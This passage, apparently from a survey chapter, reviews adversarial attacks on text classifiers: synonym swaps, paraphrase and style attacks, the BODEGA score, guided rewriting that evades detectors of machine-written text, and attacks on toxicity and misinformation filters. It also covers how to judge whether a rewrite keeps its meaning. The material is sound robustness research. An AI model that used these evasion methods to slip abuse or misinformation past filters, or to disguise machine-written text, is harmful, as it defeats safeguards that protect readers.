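All these attacks need at least the classifier's scores. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that an operator can easily hide them. The attacker then has trouble ranking the words, because removing a single word rarely changes the classifier's decision.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, get around this by working backwards. (TextDecepter had appeared a few months earlier, and both papers claim to be the first label-only attack of this kind.) Their attack has three stages:

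- To find a start, it replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the verdict changes. It gives up if replacing 30 percent of the words isn't enough.
- To reduce the changes, it restores each original word on its own and checks whether the verdict still holds. It then restores those words for good, beginning with the one that brings the text closest to the original, and stops just before the old verdict would return.
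- To improve what is left, it runs a genetic search that looks for closer synonyms or restores more words, and rejects any version that brings back the old verdict.

Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters worked backwards in the same way. The genetic search here maximises similarity to the original text, rather than the probability of the wrong label as in Alzantot and colleagues' attack, because the attacker never sees that probability.

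On IMDB reviews, with BERT as the target, the random start changed 20.1 percent of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0 percent, and the genetic search reduced it to 3.1 percent. Similarity to the original texts rose from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.89.

BERT's accuracy under this attack was 1.1 percent, compared with 13.6 percent under TextFooler, which changed about twice as many words. The attack probably did better despite having less information because Maheshwary and colleagues used many more queries, although they don't say how many. In a 215-word review, 6 percent is about 13 words, and trying up to 50 synonyms for each would take as many as 650 queries just to build the first generation. Hiding scores may therefore still be useful, since it may force an attacker to make considerably more queries.

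In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) compared seven more recent label-only attacks under a limit of 1,000 queries. An attack could change at most 10 percent of the words and had to keep the text's similarity to the original at 0.9 or higher. The targets included the large language model Qwen2.5, with and without extra training for the task.

HQAAttack was the most successful single attack against the version of Qwen2.5 that had extra training. It fooled the model on 37.5 percent of film-review sentences and 61.3 percent of Yelp reviews. Part of that gap probably comes from the 10 percent rule, which allows only one swap in a sentence of 10 to 19 words and none in a shorter one. Against the version without extra training, HQAAttack succeeded on 18.5 percent of film-review sentences, while another method, LimeAttack, succeeded on 47.2 percent. A tester who had tried only one of these attacks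 could have badly misjudged how easily one version of the model was fooled.

The attacks also tend to succeed on different texts. Chen and colleagues therefore ran three of them in sequence, with the later attacks using whatever queries were left. The sequence succeeded on 42.0 percent of the film-review sentences for the trained model, so even a fairly strong single attack had failed on some texts where evasion was possible within the same query budget.

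### Long texts and awkward sentences

TextFooler first ranks the words in a text, which takes one query per word. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, the whole attack took an average of 166 queries for texts of about 20 words, 1,134 for texts of 215 words and 4,403 for texts of 885 words, or roughly five to eight queries per word. Bethany and colleagues' limit of ten queries per claim would be too low to finish the ranking for most sentences.

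Attackers can't save many queries by reusing texts that fooled another classifier. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled two older neural networks, it labelled 90.2 percent of one set and 87.9 percent of the other correctly. *Q-FAKER* (2025) never queries the target to prepare its attack. It uses a surrogate model to create one altered sentence and makes a single attempt, so the attacker can't try again if it fails.

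The other limit is the quality of the sentences. Jin and colleagues list three common errors in TextFooler's output:

- A synonym can belong to the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".
- A replacement can break the grammar, as when a man who "is biking" became a man who "is motorcycle".
- A small change in content can matter for the task. If a text mentions only a kid, then "a kid is running" may follow from it while "a girl is running" doesn't.

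Automatic checks catch some of these errors but not all. In one film review, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" when run without its sentence-similarity check. With the check, it produced "melrose spot", which is better but still doesn't refer to the television series Melrose Place. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the checks rejected versions of a review's opening that used "harshly" and "roughly" but accepted "coldly are now two signs", which is no more grammatical.

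Better synonym lists would prevent some of these mistakes, but a word swap always keeps the original sentence structure. In "the jokes fall flat", the meaning belongs to the phrase "fall flat", and replacing either word separately gives something like "drop flat" or "fall level". A person would more likely write "hardly anyone laughed", which has a different subject and verb, and no sequence of one-word synonym swaps can produce it.

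## How can one tell that a rewritten text still means the same?

A classifier can be right to change its verdict when a rewrite changes the meaning, as it was for the film review turned from scorn to praise. Likewise, a filter that blocks the comment "Only an idiot could have written this review" is right to allow the rewrite "I didn't find this review helpful," which insults no one. If testers didn't have to check the meaning, they could replace every insult with "Good morning" and report a success rate of 100 percent.

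Published attacks contain subtler versions of this mistake. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new label. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) assessed several attacks with automatic measures and human judges. It reports that most of them fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label.

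### What the similarity measures compare

An attack may try hundreds of rewrites of a single text, too many for people to read, so researchers use automatic measures to reject those that seem to change its meaning.

The simplest measure is edit distance. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. One replacement turns "The film is not worth seeing." into "The film is now worth seeing.", which reverses the advice. Turning the original sentence into "Give it a miss.", which keeps the advice, takes 21 edits.

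Sentence-embedding similarity, which TextFooler uses to compare whole sentences, allows for different wording. But sentences that share a subject and most of their words tend to have similar embeddings, even if one contains a "not". To use invented numbers, "The film is not worth seeing." might score 0.90 against "The film is worth seeing." but only 0.70 against "Give it a miss." Any threshold low enough to accept the faithful rewrite would then also accept the opposite.

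Morris and colleagues report that similarity scores from TextFooler's sentence encoder correlated with human ratings at 0.782 on a standard benchmark. But good average performance gives little protection against an attack, because the attack searches for the unusual sentences that get past both the classifier and the similarity measure.

BERTScore gives each word in two texts an embedding that depends on its context, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities in both directions. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) points out that "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" get a high BERTScore even though they are about different products.

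BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings, largely using ratings of machine translations. It can learn that some differences between texts matter more than others, but an attacker's changes may not look much like machine translation errors.

Mutual implication tests whether each text follows from the other, using a model trained on textual entailment. Kassem and Saad calculate it as

MI(A, B) = [P(A implies B) + P(B implies A)] / 2

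where P is the model's probability for each implication. This should catch both the negation and the iPad, since neither sentence in those pairs implies the other. It should also catch omissions. "A dull script wastes a talented cast" implies "The script is dull", but the reverse isn't true.

However, averaging the two probabilities weakens this last check. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to the first sentence implying the second, and 0 to the reverse, the score is 0.5. Kassem and Saad discarded only rewrites that scored below 0.5, so such a rewrite would have passed. Using the lower of the two probabilities would be stricter. Mutual implication is also a poor test of tone. "This review is garbage" and "This review is very poor" more or less imply each other, but a moderator might treat them differently.

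Kassem and Saad used mutual implication to train their attack, TPRL, which rewrites whole sentences. They compared it with SCPN, which rewrites sentences to fit a grammatical template, and StyleAdv, which changes a text's style. The similarity scores below are averages over five datasets, with BERT as the target. For the last column, three people judged whether each of 100 film-review rewrites kept the original sentiment.

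| Attack | Cosine similarity | Mutual implication | Same sentiment, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRL | 73.6 | 89.9 | 72% |
| SCPN | 74.5 | 80.6 | 51.5% |
| StyleAdv | 74.6 | 58.3 | 32.2% |

Cosine similarity hardly distinguishes the three attacks, while mutual implication ranks them in the same order as the human judges do. This is encouraging but weak evidence for mutual implication, because the judges saw only 31 to 36 rewrites from each attack, and the attack that scores highest on mutual implication was trained to score well on it.

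### Tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues tested whether the rewrites produced by TextFooler and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues kept the meaning of the original texts. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this misleading, because people may call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. They instead asked people how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic search 2.70.

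The language was often poor too. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original text in 50 percent of TextFooler's rewrites and 32 percent of the genetic search's. People shown a mixture of real film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions could tell them apart 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human judgements to choose new thresholds, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the sentences, and they added the grammar checker. These are the results against BERT:

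| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore depended on its loose constraints. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But we can't infer from the lower success rates what share of TextFooler's original successes were valid, because the stricter attack must also have rejected many sound rewrites. Its sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 allows only tiny changes.

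The limit on single words mattered most. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two constraints, the success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9 to 87.1 percent, slightly higher than that of the original TextFooler. Even a threshold of 0.98 for the whole text therefore barely limited the attack. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate only to 15.0 percent.

TextFooler looked much stronger than the genetic search in the published results, but the two attacks had used different constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on film-review sentences under the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, its greedy search succeeded on 91.1 percent of texts and the genetic search on 95.0 percent. With stricter constraints, the rates were 10.6 and 12.0 percent. Changing the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search method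 changed it by less than four.

### The BODEGA score

A fixed threshold treats every rewrite that passes it as equally good, and it is hard to choose one that suits both a tweet and a news article. For this reason, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced a graded score as part of BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. The score for a rewrite is

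BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity

Label change is 1 if the classifier gives the rewrite a different label from the original, and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, limited to between 0 and 1. Character similarity is the Levenshtein distance converted to a similarity between 0 and 1. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts it tried to change, including those where it failed.

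In this hypothetical example, all three rewrites below of the earlier sentence "The film is not worth seeing." change the classifier's label. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text. The semantic scores are invented.

| Rewrite | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film isn't worth seeing." | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
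| "The film is now worth seeing." | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| "Give it a miss." | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The first and third rewrites are both faithful, but the third scores less than a quarter as much. Most of the difference comes from character similarity, which is low for any rewrite that uses new words. Because the three factors are multiplied, a high semantic score can't make up for low character similarity. The second rewrite recommends the film, so the classifier's new verdict is correct, yet this rewrite scores nearly as high as the first.

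Character similarity determined which of two versions of an attack scored higher in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025). One version submitted a language model's rewrites whole, and the other broke them into small changes and applied these gradually. Against a BERT propaganda detector, the whole rewrites changed 56 percent of the labels and had a BODEGA score of 0.156. The gradual version changed only 39 percent but scored 0.231. Its average semantic similarity was higher (0.71 compared with 0.54), and so was its character similarity (0.82 compared with 0.46). Without character similarity, the gradual version would have been slightly behind, since multiplying the share of changed labels by the average semantic similarity gives about 0.28 for it and 0.30 for the whole rewrites.

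### What people found in the winning attacks

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on InCrediblAE, a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over five kinds of misinformation and three classifiers. The OpenFact team came first with 0.746. Its members write in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) that they aimed to maximise this score.

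The organisers also had people check 100 successful rewrites from each team, all from attacks on a fact-checking classifier whose input is a claim and evidence from Wikipedia. Two people judged whether each rewrite preserved the original's meaning, changed it or made no sense, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

The table shows the teams' results against this classifier. The last column gives a rough estimate of each team's valid success rate, calculated by multiplying the share of labels changed by the share of checked rewrites that preserved the meaning.

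| Team and main method | Labels changed | BLEURT | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners, word changes | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact, word changes | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz, character changes | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri, word changes | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP, word and character changes | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
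| SINAI, look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores had the lowest human ratings. Their BLEURT scores were higher than every other team's except SINAI's, so the low ratings weren't due to heavy rewriting. OpenFact often changed details such as times and places. TextTrojaners chose replacements that fit the surrounding words without considering the original word. It also deleted words, which sometimes left nonsense.

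Fact-checking is an especially hard case because even a small edit, such as changing 1990 to 1991, can make a true claim false. The organisers chose this task for that reason, so the winning attacks might have kept the meaning more often in the other tasks. The people checking the rewrites also saw the changes highlighted, which may have made them stricter than ordinary readers.

Human raters gave the best ratings to teams that replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, which is not paraphrasing because the words stay the same. The organisers note that readers may distrust a text with oddly shaped letters, an effect that neither the BODEGA score nor the human check measured directly.

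### Language models and people as judges

Language models can judge far more rewrites than people can. Kassem and Saad had GPT-3.5 rate 100 rewrites from each attack on a scale from 1 (dissimilar) to 5 (similar), and rewrites from their own attack received the best ratings. But Morris and colleagues found that asking people about similarity in this way misleads them.

The model that judges a rewrite may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rewrite claims and to check that the core assertion had survived. They acknowledge the possible bias and tried to offset it with two similarity measures, whose thresholds they had calibrated against human judgements. No people checked the rewrites that the attack produced.

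This matters because their successful rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues regard this as a change of style. But suppose the false claim "The mayor doubled parking fees" becomes "The mayor reportedly doubled parking fees". If a newspaper did report it, the second claim is arguably true, and a fact-checker that accepts it hasn't clearly made a mistake. If GPT-4o treats hedging as harmless when rewriting, it may well do so when judging too. The similarity measures probably won't flag one extra word either.

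People aren't a perfect standard, since they disagree with one another. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between judges and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Przybyła and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52 for the first two judges in InCrediblAE, and Bethany and colleagues report 0.61 for meaning in their calibration study. If there were only two possible answers, both equally common, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the judges agreed on 76 percent of pairs. In the 2025 study by Przybyła and colleagues, two linguists who each chose the more faithful of two rewrites agreed 75 percent of the time.

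With this much disagreement, one person's approval is weak evidence that a particular rewrite is valid. Averages over many rewrites are more reliable. The gap between SINAI's 99 percent and TextTrojaners' 7 percent is far too large for disagreement to explain, but the gap between OpenFact's 11 percent and Palöri's 14 percent means little with 100 texts each.

### Same meaning or same label?

Some disagreement may arise because keeping the meaning and keeping the true label are different requirements. The "why" and "wherefore" example showed that the label can change while the meaning stays the same. Przybyła and colleagues describe the reverse in the paper that introduced BODEGA, where an attack on a propaganda detector altered a sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and praises the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed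 the meaning but not the true label, and the detector's verdict went from propaganda, with 94.8 percent certainty, to not propaganda, with 54.7 percent.

They count this as a good adversarial example with only a small change in meaning. Strictly speaking, the new sentence turns the "hysteria" from an obstacle into a reason. But it keeps the loaded word, so it is still propaganda and the classifier's new label is wrong.

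One of Kassem and Saad's examples has the same ambiguity. The original review says that *The Bourne Identity* proves "a fresh take is always possible", while the rewrite says it proves "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both reviews are favourable, but they give nearly opposite reasons for liking the film. People would accept the rewrite if asked only about the sentiment, but should reject it if asked about the meaning.

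What a rewrite must preserve depends on what the classifier is for. For a sentiment classifier, it may be enough that a favourable review stays favourable. For a fact-checker, the rewrite has to make the same claim, including the same dates and names. For an abuse filter, a judge needs to check whether the rewrite is still an insult, because a polite version of the same complaint can keep most of the content but lose the abuse the filter is meant to catch.

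## What changes when whole sentences are rewritten?

A paraphrasing model writes a new sentence instead of editing the old one, so it can turn "the jokes fall flat" into "hardly anyone laughed", which word substitution can't do. This gives the attacker many more rewrites to try, but also more ways to change the meaning by accident.

The simplest way for an attacker to use a paraphrase model is to generate several versions of a text and submit each one to the target classifier. The classifier's responses help the attacker choose between versions, but they don't change the paraphrase model's weights. The models in this section mostly learned to paraphrase from translations and other ordinary text.

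### Choosing a sentence structure

A cheap way to get paraphrases is back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back again. The result often keeps the structure of the original and changes only a few words. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, wanted more variety, so they trained SCPN, a model that writes a paraphrase with whatever structure the user chooses. (Kassem and Saad later compared their own attack with this one.)

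SCPN's training data consisted of more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence was a machine translation of the other's Czech version. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled the structure of both sentences, and SCPN learned to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the structure of the second. A tester using SCPN supplies only a template for the new structure, such as "noun phrase, then verb phrase" for "She drove home." Another model fills in the details of the structure, and SCPN rewrites the original sentence to fit.

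One film-review sentence in the experiment was "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer." Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, SCPN produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure." The sentiment classifier's label changed from negative to positive, although the words are almost the same.

Iyyer and colleagues made ten versions of each sentence and counted the attack as a success if the classifier mislabelled at least one of them. SCPN succeeded on 41.8 percent of the sentences, compared with 20.2 percent for ten back-translations. Crowd workers then labelled 100 successful rewrites from each method, and their labels matched the originals for 77.1 percent of the SCPN rewrites and 68.1 percent of the back-translations. The rate of valid successes was therefore roughly 32 percent for SCPN and 14 percent for back-translation, so changing the structure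 helped even after allowing for invalid rewrites.

Some templates don't suit the sentence. In a separate check, workers judged that 18 percent of SCPN's outputs weren't paraphrases and that another 19 percent were ungrammatical. Back-translation did about as badly.

### Turning paraphrases into rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used back-translation to look for faults that affect many texts at once. They translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and kept the versions that changed the classifier's verdict. To score how well a version x′ preserved the meaning of x, they used

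S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models turn x into x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that they return the original unchanged. Dividing by the second probability makes the scores of different sentences comparable.

Their program then reduced each successful rewrite to a search-and-replace rule, such as "replace 'movie' with 'film'". It discarded rules that seemed to change the meaning more than 10 percent of the time, then picked a set of the remaining rules that caused errors on as many different texts as possible. Finally, a person accepted or rejected each rule.

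Replacing "movie" with "film" reversed 2 percent of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions. For example, the label for "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" changed from negative to positive. Replacing "is" with "was" reversed 4 percent.

Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing tried to write such rules, then reviewed the program's rules and accepted those they thought preserved the meaning. The accepted rules reversed 10.9 percent of correct verdicts, compared with 3.3 percent for the rules the experts wrote. Reviewing also took less than half as long as writing.

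An attacker can apply a rule to a new text without querying the classifier. But a defender can easily use rules too. When Ribeiro and colleagues added altered texts to the training data, the share of verdicts that the rules reversed fell from 12.6 to 3.4 percent, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy.

These rules mostly make small edits and leave out much of what paraphrasing can do. In a related test on single sentences, the program's successful rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 9 characters, while people's differed by 43. People often restructured the sentence, which the back-translation score tended to penalise.

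### Changing the style

A text can also keep its content but sound like a tweet or a Bible verse. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used such changes of style in an attack called StyleAdv, which Kassem and Saad also compared with their own. StyleAdv uses an existing two-step model. A paraphraser first rewrites the sentence in a neutral style. A second model, trained to reverse that step for one particular style, then rewrites the neutral version in that style.

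StyleAdv rewrites each text in five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. If none of the versions changes the classifier's label, it generates new ones, up to 50 queries per text. In one example, a favourable review called a film an eye-opener for people who didn't know about Pentecostal practices and "hell houses". Four of the styles left the label unchanged, but the tweet version, which began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", was classified as negative. It also shortened "hell houses" to "hell", so even this showcase example lost a little of the meaning.

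Qi and colleagues compared StyleAdv with SCPN under the same query limit. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Texts | SCPN | StyleAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| News topics | 33.0% | 58.4% |
| Hate speech | 6.6% | 51.3% |

They suggest that both attacks did worse on hate speech because the classifier relies heavily on particular abusive words, which a paraphrase can't easily replace.

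For each attack, people judged 200 film-review rewrites that had fooled the classifier. Only 49.5 percent of StyleAdv's rewrites and 43 percent of SCPN's kept the original sentiment. Counting only rewrites that did, StyleAdv's success rate was probably closer to 45 percent than to 91.

Iyyer and colleagues estimated that 77.1 percent of SCPN's successful rewrites were valid, Kassem and Saad estimated 51.5 percent, and Qi and colleagues estimated 43 percent. The studies used different judges and questions, but the target classifiers probably mattered too. Iyyer and colleagues attacked a classifier with 83 percent accuracy, whereas Qi and colleagues attacked a BERT model with 92 percent accuracy. A more accurate classifier is less likely to change its label when the sentiment hasn't changed, so a larger share of its label changes will be correct because the rewrite did reverse the sentiment.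 Allowing 50 attempts instead of ten also gives the paraphraser more chances to reverse the sentiment by accident.

### New kinds of abuse

All these methods look for new wordings of the same statement. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues were more concerned with kinds of abuse that a filter's developers hadn't thought of in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024). Their rewrites aren't strictly paraphrases because they can change the meaning, for example by turning an insult into a threat, but the true label, "toxic", should stay the same.

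In discover-adapt, the method of Lal and colleagues, a large language model first lists kinds of toxicity, based either on the comment to be rewritten or on what it has learned about online forums. It then rewrites the comment to fit one of those kinds while trying to make the toxicity harder to detect. Each test against Google's Perspective left out one kind of toxicity, such as threats, and started from 25 toxic comments of other kinds. Lal and colleagues measured how many rewrites Perspective failed to flag, how many belonged to the missing kind, and how many met both conditions. The ranges below cover five kinds of toxicity. Polyjuice is an older model that makes eight types of edit, such as reordering phrases or adding a negation.

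| Method | Not flagged | Missing kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from WordNet | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Polyjuice | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Discover-adapt | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5.0% |

Polyjuice got more comments past the filter, while discover-adapt usually produced more variety. No method did both more than about 5 percent of the time. The small differences in the last column mean little because there were so few starting comments.

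The other columns may also be unreliable. Adding a negation can make an insult harmless, so Polyjuice's success rate may be inflated. Swapping synonyms also seems unlikely to produce a new kind of abuse so often. A language model classified the comments by kind of abuse, and it was between 76 and 86 percent accurate on comments with known labels, so some of the apparent variety is probably misclassification.

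### Detectors of machine-written text

The best measurements of whole-text rewriting come from classifiers that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. One advantage is that the true label is certain, because machine-written text is still machine-written after another machine paraphrases it. Researchers still need to check whether the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but only to judge whether it is useful to the attacker.

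Researchers also often set thresholds so that all the detectors wrongly flag the same share of human-written texts, such as 1 percent. This makes the detectors easier to compare and reflects how much harm a false accusation of cheating can do.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphraser that can rewrite several sentences together. Its training data came from novels with more than one English translation, since two translations of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. Krishna and colleagues shuffled the sentences of one version and trained the model to produce the other. They also gave the model measures of how much the two versions differed in wording and order, so that users could later control how much each changed.

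They ran DIPPER once on each text, without consulting the detector. These are the detection rates for text from GPT-2, at 1 percent false positives and with DIPPER on its strongest setting:

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

Paraphrasing weakened the watermark least. The watermark makes the language model favour certain words, which the detector then counts, and a paraphrase replaces only some of them. DetectGPT uses the tendency of a language model to assign a higher probability to machine-written text than to slightly altered versions of it, and paraphrasing disturbs that pattern.

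About 94 percent of these paraphrases scored higher on an automatic similarity measure than the average pair of human translations. But the detectors in the lower rows were already poor before paraphrasing, and GPT-2 was already an old model. Paraphrasing answers from the newer GPT-3.5 lowered the OpenAI classifier's result only from 40.5 to 38.1 percent.

### Rewriting with a detector as a guide

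By 2025, simple paraphrasing no longer worked against some detectors. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it increased the detection rate of two of them, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, at 1 percent false positives. The paper's method therefore uses a detector to guide the paraphraser. As a language model rewrites the text, the detector scores the likely next words, and the system chooses the one that makes the text look most human.

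This requires no training, but it needs many scores. If the guide scored ten options at each of 300 steps, a single text would take 3,000 queries. But the attacker can run the guide on their own computer and submit only the finished text to the real target.

Guided by OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, the attack reduced detection by 64.49 percent on RADAR, 98.96 percent on Fast-DetectGPT and an average of 87.88 percent across eight detectors, again at 1 percent false positives. Cheng and colleagues think it transfers well because good detectors learn similar patterns in human writing. They found only a slight loss of quality in most cases, but they measured it with automatic metrics and GPT-4o ratings.

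*Detecting the Machine* (2026) confirms that unguided rewriting is unreliable. Light rewriting by a small language model didn't make ChatGPT's text harder to detect, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. A second, heavier round of rewriting reduced one detector's detection rate from 99.5 to 67.5 percent, though with the threshold at a score of 0.5 rather than at a fixed false-positive rate.

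Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested an openly available "humanizer", a model that rewrites text to look human-written. They started with 92 passages by US federal agencies, had language models redraft them in a typical AI style, and ran the drafts through the humanizer. These are the detection rates at 5 percent false positives:

| Detector | AI drafts | After the humanizer |
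|---|---|---|
| Jev | 72.8% | 56.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| Binoculars | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| RoBERTa detector | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| RADAR | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Four of the five detectors had missed nearly all the drafts before the humanizer rewrote them, and the humanizer made the text slightly easier to detect. Their low detection rates in the last column therefore don't show that the humanizer defeated them. Only Jev, a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions, had detected enough drafts for its rate to fall much. At its default threshold, Jev also classified 24 percent of the human originals as AI-written.

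Wang and colleagues also checked whether rewriting preserved the facts. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers in their study changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in 35 to 65 percent of the documents that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings that can change without making the text false, but the range for numbers and names alone was still 11 to 58 percent. The open humanizer did much better, keeping at least 97 percent of numbers and names.

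Training a paraphraser on a detector's responses doesn't guarantee that it will evade that detector. *DAMAGE* (2025) trained a humanizer against its own detector, which had been trained on data that included many humanized texts. The detector still caught 93.2 percent of the rewritten texts at its default threshold and all of them at a threshold with a 5 percent false positive rate.

### Surface cues and meaning

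A surface cue is a feature of the wording that happens to correlate with a label in the training data, such as the order of clauses or the choice between "movie" and "film". A faithful rewrite can change such cues without changing the true label. Suppose two classifiers both give a score of 0.90 to a review on the earlier imaginary film site, where the threshold is 0.50. In the first, 0.40 of the score comes from the review's content and up to 0.50 from its wording, so a rewrite that removes all the negative cues scores 0.40 and gets through. In the second, 0.70 comes from the content and at most 0.20 from the wording, so no faithful rewrite can score below 0.70. This difference between the classifiers only shows up when someone tests them with paraphrases.

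Real classifiers don't split their scores so neatly, and one that represents meaning can still misclassify an unusual sentence. An attacker with many attempts will look for such sentences. The argument also applies only if the paraphraser keeps the meaning, and about half of StyleAdv's successes on film reviews did not.

Detectors of machine-written text have to rely on wording rather than meaning, because a person and a machine can write the same thing. Paraphrasing changes the wording, so high evasion rates against these detectors are weak evidence that paraphrases would evade filters for abuse or misinformation, where the meaning determines the correct label.

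Krishna and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a company's model had already produced the same content. In their method, the company stores everything its model writes and compares each new text with the collection. With 15 million stored texts and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the method caught 97.3 percent of DIPPER's paraphrases of text in the style of books and 80.4 percent of those in the style of Wikipedia.

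The best version of the search matched words rather than meaning. It caught 97.8 percent of the strongest paraphrases of GPT-2's answers, while a search using sentence embeddings caught 87.7 percent. DIPPER had evidently kept enough of the original words for this to work. The low success rates on hate speech may have a similar explanation, since a paraphrase that keeps an abusive word also keeps the cue that the classifier relies on.

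## How is a paraphrasing model trained against a classifier?

A learned attacker also learns from the target classifier's responses, unlike most of the paraphrasers in the last section. This training makes it more likely to produce paraphrases that fool the classifier, including for texts it wasn't trained on.

Ordinary training needs examples of correct answers, and nobody knows in advance which paraphrases will fool a particular classifier. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that received a high reward. The paraphraser is the policy, written π. Given a text x, it assigns a probability π(x′ | x) to every possible rewrite x′. The action is writing one of these rewrites, and the reward r is high if the classifier misclassifies the rewrite and the rewrite meets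 the meaning constraint.

### The policy-gradient update

The simplest training method, REINFORCE, samples a rewrite and adjusts the paraphraser's weights to reduce

loss = −(r − b) · log π(x′ | x)

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts on the same text. If the rewrite earned more than the baseline, reducing the loss raises its probability. If it earned less, its probability falls. The classifier affects the loss only through r, so the attacker needs its scores but not its gradients.

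Every word in a paraphrase gets the same reward. If one word fooled the classifier, the update also makes all the other words in the paraphrase more likely, and it takes many samples to average out this error.

Most versions also penalise the paraphraser for drifting away from the original model, ρ. They replace r − b with

r − b − β · [log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x)]

The average of the bracketed term over the paraphraser's rewrites is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The penalty discourages sentences that the original paraphraser would almost never write, because many of them are nonsense.

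The earlier sentence "A dull script wastes a talented cast" had a negativity score of 0.96. Suppose the paraphraser can write only three rewrites of it, and the reward is the drop in the score if the rewrite keeps the meaning and zero otherwise. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Rewrite | Probability | Negativity score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A boring script squanders a gifted cast." | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
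| "The cast deserved a livelier script." | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| "A sharp script serves a talented cast." | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

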